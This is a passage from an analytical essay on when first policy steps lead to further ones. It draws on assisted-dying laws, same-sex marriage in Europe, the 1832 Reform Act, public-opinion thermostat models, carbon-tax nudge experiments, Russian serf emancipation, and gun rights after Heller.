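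So the 2021 extension explains very little of the gap between Canada's 5% and Oregon's 1%. The design of the original laws is a likelier explanation. A clinician administers the drug in nearly all Canadian cases, whereas Oregon requires patients to take it themselves. Canada's requirement that death be "reasonably foreseeable" can also cover people with much longer to live than Oregon's limit of six months.

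Most of the 29% increase in Oregon's assisted-dying prescriptions in 2023 was probably among Oregonians who could have applied under the old residency rule. The Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026) attributed the increase largely to the end of that rule, which would make it mostly growth in eligibility. But the increase was roughly 125 prescriptions, and only 24 people from outside Oregon received one in all of 2024. The rule change could account for most of the increase only if far more people from outside Oregon received prescriptions in 2023.

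The distinction between growth in eligibility and growth in use has limits. Doctors may gradually read a vague criterion such as "reasonably foreseeable" more broadly, which would widen eligibility without any amendment but appear in the official totals as growth in use. Use may also affect eligibility later, because more families and doctors will have experience of assisted dying, which could build support for a wider law or turn people against it. And for people who object to any assisted death, growth in use matters just as much as growth in eligibility.

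### Why one limit held and the other did not

Oregon and Canada differ most in what judges required of them. In June 1997, a few months before Oregon's law took effect, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal Constitution contains no right to assisted suicide. It applied ordinary rational-basis review, one of the conditions Volokh thought would make a first step safer. Oregon could then draw its line where it liked. In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), by contrast, Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on assisted dying for competent adults with a grievous and irremediable condition that causes intolerable suffering. It did not require that the person be dying. Parliament responded in 2016 with a law narrower than the ruling, so a challenge was very likely.

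There was also a good argument against the Canadian limit. If the law is meant to relieve suffering, someone who faces many years of it has at least as strong a claim as someone who faces a few weeks. The same argument applies to Oregon's six-month rule, but no court or legislature there has acted on it. The rule's defenders can at least point out that Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, also uses a six-month prognosis to decide who qualifies for hospice care. Other American states that copied Oregon's law have kept the same limit, but they are not independent evidence that such a limit holds, because their legislators could see that Oregon's had.

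Whether Canada's first step led to its second depends on what would have happened without the 2016 law. If Parliament had passed no law at all, the Supreme Court's ruling would have taken effect without a requirement of foreseeable death, and people who were not dying would probably have had access to assisted dying almost five years earlier than they did. Compared with that outcome, the 2016 law delayed the second step. Parliament could instead have kept the old ban by invoking the "notwithstanding clause", which lets Canadian legislatures override some constitutional rights for renewable five-year periods. Compared with that, the 2016 law made the second step more likely. The government had shown little interest in the override, which suggests that the first alternative was more realistic.

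The postponements for mental illness are better evidence that a slope can stop. B was already law, with a start date, and would have taken effect if Parliament had done nothing. Instead, Parliament delayed it twice and may now cancel it. Ten years after the first law required three reviews, federal law does not fully allow any of the three extensions.

### Civil unions and marriage

Volokh's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (2005) used the history of sexual privacy to show that assurances that a legal change will stay limited have often proved wrong in American family law. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives, relying on the rights of married couples. Three justices wrote that the decision did not interfere with laws against "sexual promiscuity or misconduct". Seven years later the Court extended the right to unmarried couples.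 In 1973 it used both decisions to support a right to abortion, and in 2003 it began its reasoning with *Griswold* when it struck down laws against homosexual conduct.

Something similar happened with laws on discrimination. Vermont's Supreme Court relied partly on the state's earlier gay-rights laws when it ruled in 1999 that same-sex couples must have access to the benefits of marriage. The legislature responded with civil unions, and in 2009 it replaced them with marriage.

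Volokh acknowledged that changing attitudes might explain these sequences, and he also gave an example of a predicted slippery slope that did not occur. Tennessee's Supreme Court once refused to recognize an interracial marriage from another state, partly because it reasoned that the state would then have to accept incestuous and polygamous marriages. American courts later accepted interracial marriage everywhere and had no trouble distinguishing it from the other two.

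Europe offers more cases in which A was a civil union or registered partnership and B was marriage:

| Country | Civil unions from | Same-sex marriage from | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2001 | 3 |
| Germany | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| England and Wales | 2005 | 2014 | 9 |
| Switzerland | 2007 | 2022 | 15 |
| Austria | 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| Ireland | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
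| Czech Republic | 2006 | None | 20 so far |
| Hungary | 2009 | None | 17 so far |
| Croatia | 2014 | None | 12 so far |
| Italy | 2016 | None | 10 so far |

Court rulings also help explain why some limits lasted. Italy's Constitutional Court held in 2010 that the constitution did not require the state to let same-sex couples marry. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had to give them some form of legal recognition, but not necessarily marriage. Italy's 2016 civil unions law met that requirement, whereas Canada's MAID law was narrower than the ruling that prompted it. To win enough votes, the Italian law's sponsors had also dropped a clause on adopting a partner's child. No parliamentary majority for same-sex marriage has formed since.

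In Austria, this kind of compromise became harder to justify as registered partnerships gained nearly all the legal consequences of marriage. In 2017 the Constitutional Court reasoned that keeping two such similar institutions separate mainly served to mark same-sex couples as different, and it ordered the state to open marriage to them. Hungary and Croatia have protected the distinction between partnerships and marriage by defining marriage in their constitutions as a union of a man and a woman.

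We can't tell from this whether civil unions generally brought marriage closer. Denmark was the first country to register same-sex partnerships, but it took another 23 years to allow same-sex marriage. Perhaps partnerships gave Danish couples enough of what they wanted to slow the campaign. Spain opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2005 without ever having had a national civil-union law, so civil unions are not a necessary step towards marriage. The countries without same-sex marriage also differ from the others in public opinion and the strength of religious parties, and they might have refused it with or without civil unions.

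Italy's ten years of civil unions are also too short a period to show that its settlement will last. Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each had civil unions for more than ten years before legalizing same-sex marriage.

### The Reform Act of 1832

The British Reform Act of 1832 lasted longer before a major extension. Before the act, some nearly empty boroughs elected two members of the House of Commons, while Manchester and Birmingham had none of their own. The act abolished dozens of such boroughs, gave seats to industrial towns, and extended the vote in boroughs to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year. About one in five adult men in England and Wales could then vote. The possible next step was to give the vote to working men in general.

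The government presented the 1832 Reform Act as final. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that its purpose was to end hopes of universal suffrage, not to encourage them. Robert Peel, the leading opponent in the Commons, made a slippery slope argument, saying that he did not want to open a door he saw no prospect of closing. After the act passed, even Peel accepted it as a final settlement. In 1837 Lord John Russell, who had introduced the bill, opposed further reform so firmly that radicals called him "Finality Jack".

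For two decades Parliament resisted a large popular movement. The Chartists, who demanded a vote for every man, presented petitions with over a million signatures in 1839 and about three million in 1842. Both times, MPs refused by wide margins to hear the petitioners. But in 1852 Russell himself proposed to lower the property threshold. That bill failed, as did others in 1854, 1859, 1860 and 1866. In 1867 a minority Conservative government under the Earl of Derby and Benjamin Disraeli carried an act that gave the vote to most male householders in the boroughs and roughly doubled the electorate.

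The number of voters in England and Wales had already risen from about 650,000 in 1833 to just over a million in 1866, while the £10 rule stayed the same. The population had grown, and rising rents had pushed more homes over the threshold.

At least two of the conditions for a lasting compromise were missing. Nobody could explain why a man in a £10 house was fit to vote and a man in a £9 house was not, so opponents of a lower figure could only answer with another figure. And by the 1860s the leaders of both parties expected some reform and wanted the credit for it. The Conservatives helped to defeat a moderate Liberal bill in 1866 and passed a broader one the next year, so a change of government no longer protected the act. Fewer of the men who had negotiated the settlement remained, too. Lord Palmerston, who had sat in Grey's cabinet and later resisted further reform as prime minister, died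 in 1865.

Whether 35 years counts as stability depends on what people wanted from the 1832 Reform Act. It failed as a final settlement but worked well as a way to postpone a mass electorate, since a man of 30 who feared one in 1832 was 65 before the law changed. The answer also depends on which later reform counts as B. Parliament did not give all men the vote, the Chartists' central demand, until 1918, 86 years after the act.

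Historians can't know whether rejecting reform in 1832 would have brought democracy sooner or later. When the House of Lords rejected an earlier version of the bill in October 1831, riots broke out in Nottingham, Bristol and elsewhere. Thomas Macaulay, a supporter of the bill, had already urged the Commons to "reform, that you may preserve". If he was right, the act delayed democracy by preventing a revolution or a more radical bill. But without the act, the government might also have put down the unrest and kept the old system for another generation, in which case the act brought democracy closer.

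### How much these cases can show

The age of a limit is weaker evidence than it seems. Oregon's law is now 29 years old, and at the same age the Reform Act was also intact. Suppose that a legislature has a 1-in-35 chance each year of extending a law. The chance that it leaves the law alone for 29 years is then

(34/35)²⁹ ≈ 0.43.

Oregon's record would therefore be unsurprising even if its law were as prone to extension as that assumption implies. But the 29-year record is evidence against the quick extension that many opponents of assisted dying feared.

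The number of cases is also small, and the well-known ones tend to be reforms that changed dramatically or that one side found useful in an argument. Canada is famous because its law changed so fast, and Oregon partly because campaigners cite it as the opposite. Limits that nobody challenges get little study. For example, the rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days was little known outside the field until researchers could come close to reaching that limit.

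Hindsight makes these explanations look stronger than they are. With six conditions for a lasting compromise and only a handful of cases, anyone who knows how a case ended can usually find a condition that fits. The role of courts seems the best supported, because it distinguishes Oregon from Canada and Italy from Austria, and because the judges gave their reasons in writing. But Canada's government could have appealed the 2019 ruling and did not.

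A stronger test would start with every place that seriously considered A, including those that rejected it, and follow them all for the same length of time. This might be possible for civil unions, since dozens of countries have debated them, but the countries that adopted them would still differ in other ways from those that did not. The test is not possible for the Reform Act, because Britain is the only case and it passed the bill.

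## Partial concessions that lower the demand for more

Macaulay's advice to "reform, that you may preserve" rests on the idea that a limited reform, A, can reduce demand for a larger one, B. If the government grants A, some people who would have demanded B are satisfied and stop campaigning. If it refuses, some people who would have settled for A may become angry enough to demand B. Volokh described this second danger as a common argument for compromise, as when opponents of a total gun ban accept a modest control because voters might otherwise insist on the ban.

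Satisfaction with A and anger over its defeat both make A stabilizing, but showing each effect requires different evidence. Suppose B has a 20% chance of passing if nobody proposes A, a 15% chance if A is adopted, and a 30% chance if A is defeated after a bitter public fight. Once A is on the agenda, adopting it lowers the chance of B by 15 percentage points compared with refusing it, but only 5 of those points come from satisfaction. The other 10 come from the fight, which opponents of B could have avoided by keeping A off the agenda.

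Donations give some evidence that a victory satisfies a movement's supporters. Volokh cited a history of Prohibition which reported that gifts to anti-alcohol groups fell dramatically once the ban was in place, partly because prominent supporters thought they had won for good. He also cited research finding that environmental groups received more in donations under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush than under President Clinton, after allowing for other factors. But a movement whose supporters relax may find it harder to defend the first step. Opponents of Prohibition built a well-funded campaign, and the country repealed the ban in 1933.

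### The public as a thermostat

Government spending offers a way to test the pressure valve on the public as a whole. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared American voters to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once the room is warm enough. The public has a preferred level of policy, P*, which is that of the median person, and the government supplies a level P. The demand for more, R, is the difference:

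R = P* − P.

If the public's preferred level of policy (P*) is 5 and the current level (P) is 0, the demand for more (R) is 5. If the government then raises P to 3, R falls to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about how much they want. If the government raises P past 5, R becomes negative and the public wants less.

Wlezien tested this with the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since 1973 whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. He subtracted the percentage who answered "too much" from the percentage who answered "too little", and compared yearly changes in this net support with changes in congressional appropriations between 1977 and 1991. Because P* can't be observed directly, he had to estimate how it changed. For defense he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union, and for social programs he used their economic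 expectations.

Defense spending fitted the model well. Each 1% real increase in appropriations went with a fall of 2.7 percentage points in net support for more spending. The fitted equation also implies that net support would have risen by about 11.5 points in a year with no real increase and no change in feelings about the Soviet Union. Appropriations would have had to grow by roughly 4.3% a year to keep net support steady, so the level of spending the public wanted was probably rising for other reasons. Fifteen annual observations are not many, but the main result held when Wlezien left out the two years with the largest increases.

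Social spending fitted this pattern much less well. Wlezien looked at big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare, and found that people responded reliably to a program's own appropriations only for welfare. They responded to the total for all five, but a 1% increase lowered net support by only 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the figure for defense. Wlezien's explanation was that people hear a good deal about the defense budget and something about whether a president is cutting "social programs", but very little about any one program. If so, a concession that hardly anyone notices does not reduce the demand for more.

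People also seemed to react to Congress's decisions rather than to the money actually spent. Once Wlezien had controlled for appropriations, actual spending had no separate effect on opinion. The Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), with Wlezien and the political scientist Stuart Soroka, reported that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good signal of policy's direction. If so, a first step can lower demand for more before it has affected the problem, and perhaps even if it never does.

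The thermostat model fits cases in which B is a larger amount of A, as with budgets. It is less informative about gun registration and confiscation, which differ in kind. People who are satisfied once guns are registered may never have wanted them confiscated.

### When the step changes what people want

The basic model assumes that raising P leaves P* alone, but people may want more of a policy, or less, once they have seen it in operation. The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers and is not part of Wlezien's work. Suppose that each unit of policy raises the desired level by b units. If the public wanted 5 at the start, the pressure is

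R = 5 + bP − P = 5 − (1 − b)P.

A step from 0 to 3 then has these effects:

| b | Desired level after the step | Pressure after the step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

The pressure was 5 before the step, so the step reduces it only if b is below 1, meaning that the desired level rises by less than the step itself. A negative b means that the policy disappoints people, as when a gun register proves useless. Wlezien found that net support for defense spending fell as appropriations rose, which implies that b was below 1 on average. The weak results for single social programs could mean either that b was close to 1 or, as Wlezien thought, that few people noticed the changes.

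A step can relieve pressure and still make a distant B more likely. If b is 0.5 and the government keeps raising P until the public is satisfied, it stops at 10, where 5 + 0.5P equals P, rather than at 5. Someone who fears a policy of 8 could see the pressure fall after every step and policy still go past 8. Falling demand for "more" is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it seems, unless we also know whether people's idea of "enough" has changed.

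### Green nudges and the carbon tax

Experiments can compare adopting A with not adopting it more directly than the history of assisted dying or civil unions can, because researchers randomly choose who encounters A. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities ran six such experiments, published in 2019. A was a green-energy "nudge", a rule that gives households renewable electricity unless they opt out, and B was a carbon tax, usually described as $40 a ton.

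In the first experiment, 201 Americans recruited online imagined they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them adopted it. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. A repeat with 800 people found smaller drops, from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the researchers stressed what the tax would cost. Neither drop was statistically significant by itself.

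The green-energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. In the same experiment, the researchers paired the tax with an unrelated nudge, which enrolled workers in a pension plan by default, to test whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. With that pairing, support for the tax stayed at 44%.

The next design comes closest to a first step followed by a second. Among participants who decided on the nudge before considering the tax, 43% backed the tax, compared with 61% of those who decided on the tax first. The gap was almost the same for retirement policy, where a savings nudge lowered support for expanding Social Security from 59% to 41%. The order made no difference to support for the nudges, so participants were not generally turning down whatever came second.

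The effect also appeared among people with policy expertise. The sample was 641 alumni of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, more than half of whom said they had worked in roles that influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76% when they considered it first and 59% when they considered the nudge first. The gap for Social Security was smaller, 64% against 54%, and was not statistically significant.

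Across the climate experiments, the nudge lowered support for the tax by about three-tenths of a standard deviation (pooled d = 0.30). Psychologists would usually call that small to moderate, but it is large enough to decide a close vote.

In the last experiment the researchers tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the nudge came first. It rose to 72% when people who saw the nudge first were also told that the nudge would cut emissions only a little. Telling them that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80% throughout. Participants had generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, and the researchers concluded that it had offered false hope of dealing with climate change at little cost.

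People made these hypothetical choices within a few minutes. If the relief depends on an exaggerated belief about A, it might fade over the years as A's results come in, as it did when the researchers supplied the facts. It might also last, because most voters never look up what a policy achieved.

### Later tests of crowding out

Other researchers have asked whether people who think about their own green habits become less willing to support climate policy. In these studies, the first step is something the person has done rather than a policy on offer. An earlier experiment in Japan found that people who ticked off their energy-saving habits on a checklist were less likely to support a higher carbon tax.

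*Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) repeated the checklist with 3,182 Americans and varied the description of the tax. When the researchers described it as costing the average consumer about $60 a month, people who had completed the checklist supported it slightly less than people who had not (d = 0.16), and were more likely to say the tax was unfair because they already did many things to conserve resources. But the checklist made no difference when the researchers described the tax as a charge on industry, or when participants also wrote about how their habits related to their values.

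A second experiment tested only the personal-cost version of the tax, with 1,599 people. The checklist lowered the share of supporters from about 50% to 45%, but the difference was not significant on the researchers' main measure. Among people who also explained how their habits reflected their values, identity and views about society, 57% supported the tax, more than in the other groups. Pooling both experiments, Sparkman and colleagues estimated that the checklist alone lowered support by d = 0.12. Support depended far more on how the researchers described the tax, and was almost a full standard deviation higher when industry appeared to pay.

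Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no sign in Iran or Australia that seeing personal climate measures crowds out support for government ones. They asked 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students to rate the effectiveness of ten climate measures. One group saw mostly measures aimed at personal behavior, another saw mostly government policies such as taxes and regulations, and a third saw an equal mix. In a second experiment, about 625 members of the Australian public either rated eight measures, all personal or all governmental, or took a science quiz. What people saw did not significantly affect their support for government climate policies, how much systemic change they thought necessary, or how much responsibility they gave the government.

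One result from the Australian public suggested crowding out. People who said they mostly encountered individual measures in daily life supported government policies slightly less. But they were also less likely to believe that individual measures could replace government ones, and the correlation cannot show which attitude came first.

The contrast with the American experiments is smaller than it first appears. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate measures, whereas participants in the American experiments could adopt a cheap policy in place of an expensive one. Seeing a list of household tips may not make anyone feel that the government has acted. Sample size also matters. With about 200 people per group, the experiment on the Australian public had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 but would usually have missed one of 0.12. The Iranian groups were about half that size.

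*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), an experiment outside the United States climate-tax debate, did find crowding out. It reported that people in the agricultural sector who had been thinking about cheap ways to cut emissions gave less support to national climate policy, and that the effect was stronger among those who worried more. If that is right, a small step may do the most to calm the people whose worry would otherwise have driven the campaign for larger ones.

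Raimi (2021) reviewed this research in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* and judged the effects often small and avoidable. Raimi recommended telling people honestly how much a measure achieves and presenting it as one part of a larger goal. This also seems to work for geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, which some scientists fear will weaken support for cutting emissions. Telling people that geoengineering cannot solve climate change alone reduced or removed that effect.

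Raimi also found that crowding out is less likely when two actions seem similar. Despite the apparent conflict, this is probably consistent with the experiment in which the green-energy nudge reduced support for the carbon tax and the pension nudge did not. People can treat A as a substitute for B only if both address the same problem. When they do, people who see A and B as parts of one effort are less likely to think that A is enough.

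### Exhaustion, clear consciences and symbolic laws

Demand can also fall because people give up. Schraub's *Sticky Slopes* (*California Law Review*, 2013) attributes one type of sticky slope, exhaustion, to weariness with efforts against inequality that bring "seemingly little effect". From outside, exhaustion looks like a pressure valve, since in both cases the campaign for B goes quiet after A. But a good report on A's results would strengthen a pressure valve, which depends on people thinking that A worked, and might end exhaustion, which depends on their thinking that it did not.

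Schraub's aversive type, where people take their support for A as proof that they are not prejudiced, resembles what psychologists call moral licensing, in which one good deed leaves people feeling entitled to skip the next, or even to do something selfish. The energy-saving checklist is a fair analogy. Its effect disappeared when people connected their habits with their values, which suggests that the effect is fragile. A voter who backed A out of a commitment to equality may see B as the next thing that commitment requires, while one who regards A as a favor already done may feel that nothing more is due. Results on carbon taxes may not carry over to racial prejudice, though, because people have stronger reasons to protect their self-image when prejudice is at issue.

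A visible success can lower demand for further change among people who did nothing to bring it about. Psychologists surveyed Americans before and after Barack Obama's election as president in 2008. After the election, participants were more likely to think racism had become less of a problem and gave less support to policies against racial inequality. The election was not a policy and changed no law on discrimination. Because it was a single event with no comparison group, other events in those months may also have contributed to the shift.

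The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in the 1960s that governments often produce this kind of relief with laws that do little. In Edelman's account, a large, poorly organized public feels threatened, for instance by monopolies, and the legislature passes a law that appears to deal with the threat. The law reassures the public, which then loses interest. Small, well-organized groups, such as the regulated companies, keep watching and influence how officials apply the law, so they often keep most of what they had. Edelman thought the laws that politicians surrounded with the most symbolism often changed the distribution of money and power the least.

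The carbon-tax experiments fit the first part of this argument quite well, because a policy with a small effect lowered demand for one with a large effect until the researchers told people how small the first effect was. Wlezien's finding that opinion follows appropriations rather than spending fits too. But Edelman reasoned mainly from cases in which a law passed and the public fell silent, and public interest in most subjects fades whether or not anyone legislates. To show that the law caused the silence, one would need to compare these cases with similar threats that led to no law, which are harder to find. The argument also implies that symbolic relief can end abruptly, for example after a scandal reveals that the law was never enforced.

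### The emancipation of Russia's serfs

Some concessions have fed the unrest they were meant to prevent. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II warned Moscow's nobles that if the state did not abolish serfdom "from above", the peasants might end it "from below". Serfs were peasants bound to a noble's land. They owed labor or payments to the landowner, who could flog or sell them. The tsar freed the serfs in February 1861.

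Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, chose this case because it ought to have favored the pressure valve. Preventing revolt was a main purpose of the reform, and the serfs' complaints were mostly about material things that a government could grant. They assembled a new dataset of peasant disturbances across the regions that the reform affected and compared the serfs with the "state peasants", who lived on government land. State peasants were roughly as numerous and had gained legal freedoms about two decades earlier, so the emancipation did not apply to them. The estimated effect of the reform is

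(change in unrest among former serfs) − (change in unrest among state peasants).

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a bad harvest across the country. It assumes that unrest in the two groups would have changed by about the same amount without the reform.

Unrest among former serfs rose sharply after the tsar's manifesto, and the government used soldiers to put it down. Even after the first wave passed, disturbances through the 1860s were larger and more likely to bring out troops than they had been before emancipation.

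The terms of the reform help explain why. Serfs gained their personal freedom at once, along with the right to buy their houses and gardens, but many had expected to get the fields for free. If the landowner agreed, peasants could take a quarter of the maximum plot for free. Otherwise the landowner could keep the land and charge them for its use, or sell it to them through the state, and the village then owed the state payments for 49 years. Nobody could leave the village community without paying off their share of the debt. Landowners drew up the charters that set plots and dues, and they did not have to consult the peasants. About half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863 lacked the peasants' signatures.

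Disturbances over the reform were most common where fertile soil made land worth fighting for and where the village commune had long organized farm work and could also organize protest. Finkel and colleagues concluded that peasants were disappointed with what they got and had also come to expect more from acting together. In terms of the thermostat model, the tsar's promise raised the desired level of reform more than the landowners' version raised the actual level.

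Finkel and Gehlbach's *The Tocqueville Paradox*, named after Alexis de Tocqueville's conjecture that reform provokes unrest, turns this into a general model in which people treat the promise of reform as a kind of contract and rebel when the local officials or landowners who must carry it out deliver less. When these local actors largely control the reform, a more ambitious promise leads them to deliver more but also makes rebellion more likely. Their *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* describes similar unrest after revolutionary France abolished feudalism and after the Ottoman Empire ended tax farming, the sale of the right to collect taxes.

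This research does not show that Alexander should have kept serfdom. He had announced in December 1858 that it would soon end, and the comparison with state peasants does not show what the serfs would have done if he had changed his mind. The riots after the House of Lords rejected the British reform bill in 1831 suggest that withdrawing a concession people already expect can be dangerous. More pressure did not quickly win the peasants the next step, either. They kept paying for their land until the government canceled the remaining payments in 1907.

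### Relief or appetite

Whether a concession relieves pressure seems to depend first on whether people think it has solved the problem. Volokh argued that measures too weak to achieve their supporters' goals are likely to lead to broader proposals. One columnist who favored confiscating all guns backed a ban on assault weapons while admitting that it would have little practical effect. When such a law visibly fails, its supporters can argue that it did not go far enough, and its opponents can argue that such laws do not work. Demand for the next step then depends on which side the public believes.

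People also measure success against different standards. Greene, in *Are We There Yet?*, summarized research in which white Americans tended to compare race relations with the past and conclude that the country had achieved equality, while other Americans compared them with an ideal and thought equality was still far off. A reform could satisfy the first group and leave the second as determined to seek more as it was before. This gives a movement reason to argue about what its victories mean, as *Sticky Slopes* observed.

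It also matters whether people see benefits from A that they had not expected. The top rate of the American federal income tax was 7% in 1913 and 91% for much of the 1950s. Two world wars account for much of the rise, but it had also become clear that the tax could raise a great deal of money. New demand can also come from different people. Congress banned job discrimination by race, sex and religion in 1964, by age in 1967 and by disability in 1990, and Volokh found it hard to imagine the later bans without the first. Even if the first law satisfied the civil-rights movement, older and disabled workers could still learn from it what they might ask for.

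A successful first step can both reduce demand for more, by addressing the original complaint, and increase it, by showing that the method works. Demand is more likely to fall when what people wanted can be fully provided. A town that wanted a bridge will probably stop asking once it has one, but a treasury that has found a reliable source of revenue can always use more money.

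## Fixed limits that are hard to change

When a first step increases the demand for the next, as a productive tax does, policy may stop only if something blocks further steps. A limit can do this, but people often confuse how clear a limit is with how hard it is to change. A bright line is clear enough that everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. An entrenched rule is hard to change, for example because an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes.

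A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a bright line, but a town council may be able to change it in one evening. The U.S. Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" is very hard to amend, but judges still disagree about what it covers. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes degrees of entrenchment from provisional to permanent. Rules can also be hard to change for purely political reasons. A pension program may survive because its recipients would vote out anyone who cut it. The law professors Levinson and Sachs call this "functional entrenchment".

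The American voting age is a bright line and is entrenched, though nobody thinks that 18 is the uniquely correct age. Rizzo and Whitman argued that the age might drift up or down if officials judged each person's right to vote individually, and that the Constitution prevents this. However, the 1971 amendment only prevents the age from rising. It forbids states to deny citizens of 18 or over the vote because of their age, but lets them extend the vote to younger people. Takoma Park, Maryland, gave 16-year-olds a vote in city elections in 2013. Eighteen is still the normal age, so something other than entrenchment seems to keep it from falling.

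### Why people stop at some lines

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why some limits hold without legal protection. He observed that most bargains could end at many different points that both sides would prefer to no agreement, so both know that either side could concede a little more. A negotiator can stand firm only at a point where the other side expects them to. These expectations tend to converge on a focal point, an outcome that stands out from its neighbors.

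A negotiator who has been demanding 60% can come down to 50% and stop there, but at 49% the other side will assume that the retreat is going to continue. Retreating troops can likewise make a stand at a river. Such positions can be defended because the other side can't name another obvious place to stop.

A focal point doesn't have to be fair. When countries argued in the 1940s about how to share the costs of a United Nations relief agency, they considered many formulas and settled on 1% of gross national product, which Schelling called the roundest conceivable number. Both sides in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas in battle. In an extract in the blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling points out that a rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and where, which a complete ban avoids.

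This suggests that a first step is safer if it ends at a point with no close neighbor. A law that lets the police use street cameras but never face recognition is easier to defend than one that allows face recognition for 16 listed crimes, because someone can always propose a seventeenth. But if a focal point is lost, the next one may be far away. Once the troops have given up the river, the next good place to stop may be many miles back. We should therefore expect such lines to move rarely, but a long way when they do.

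Schelling's evidence came mostly from small, informal experiments in which people had to coordinate without talking to each other. They were good at it, and Schelling inferred that the kind of expectations they relied on also matter when people can talk. The inference is plausible, but it concerns bargains between parties who want an agreement, and many people who want to move a legal limit would be happy to have none.

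### Good distinctions that do not hold

A line can have a good reason behind it and still fail to hold. In *Which slopes are slippery?*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) distinguished between a reasonable distinction, for which someone can give a decent argument, and an effective one, which people can defend in their society. He also separated two objections to stepping onto a slope. The "horrible result" argument is that the slope leads to something horrible at the bottom. The "arbitrary result" argument is that any stopping place on the slope would be arbitrary. Showing that a reasonable line exists may answer the second objection, but it answers the first only if people will stick to the line.

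One reason people may not notice how far a policy has moved is that each step changes what they compare the next one with. The survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes Williams on the forger Han van Meegeren, who sold his paintings as works by Vermeer. Experts compared each new forgery with a group of "Vermeers" that already included earlier forgeries, so they accepted worse and worse ones. The poor quality became obvious only when someone compared the latest paintings with genuine Vermeers alone.

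The survey describes a similar effect that the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford found in the laboratory. They asked people whether an area deserved an official status for natural beauty, based on the number of animal species that lived there. A significant number of those who said no changed their minds after learning that a similar area had received the status. The researchers acknowledged that moral cases are harder to quantify than numbers of species, so the effect may be weaker or stronger where people judge similarity in other ways.

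Predicting which distinctions will hold is hard. Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, argued that people may be inclined to cross a line for psychological or political reasons even after someone has shown where to draw it. David Enoch's *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001) objects to slippery slope arguments on the grounds that if we are bad at keeping to some distinctions, we are probably also bad at identifying them, and so at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones.

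### Whether a gun right softened opposition to gun control

Entrenching a limit can avoid this problem, because opponents of B no longer have to trust other people's sense of where to stop. Volokh suggested for this reason that a right to own guns could help modest controls to pass. In a later restatement, *Slippery Slope June*, he called such limits "regulation-enabling".

Suppose that 35% of voters support gun registration, 40% oppose registration itself, and 25% would support it if they did not fear that it would lead to confiscation. Registration fails. If a court then rules out confiscation, registration can pass, but only if more than three-fifths of the voters who feared confiscation believe that the ruling will last.

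The fear had some basis when Volokh wrote. Washington, D.C., and Chicago had largely banned handguns, and in a 1999 survey 54.3% of people in the Northeast supported banning handgun possession except by the police and other authorized people. Elsewhere, support ranged from about 30% to 41%.

The scholars Robert Cottrol and Raymond Diamond had made this prediction before Volokh. In 1991 they wrote that if courts clearly intended to enforce the Second Amendment, people could debate gun controls on their usefulness, without fearing that each was a step toward prohibition. But Volokh also described the risk that a recognized right might change how judges and voters think about guns, and eventually lead them to undo even modest controls.

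In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defense, and it struck down Washington's ban. The majority said that the right had limits and that the ruling did not cast doubt on many existing laws, such as those against gun possession by felons. Two years later, the Court applied the right to states and cities.

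In the courts, the ruling at first worked much as Volokh had hoped. Judges upheld most of the gun laws challenged over the next decade. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the basic requirement to register handguns in 2011. A city could therefore require registration but could no longer ban handguns, the combination that Volokh's worried gun owner had wanted.

Opposition to small controls did not noticeably soften. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut elementary school in December 2012, the Senate considered a bill to require background checks for sales at gun shows and over the internet. The National Rifle Association opposed the bill even though it also prohibited a federal gun register. In April 2013 the bill won 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed, and only four Republicans supported it. The number of states that let people carry a concealed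 handgun without a permit rose from two in 2008 to 29 in 2024.

The best evidence for the prediction is the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022, which tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded state programs for taking guns from dangerous people. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. But it passed 14 years after *Heller* and a month after another elementary school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas, so the shooting is the more obvious explanation.

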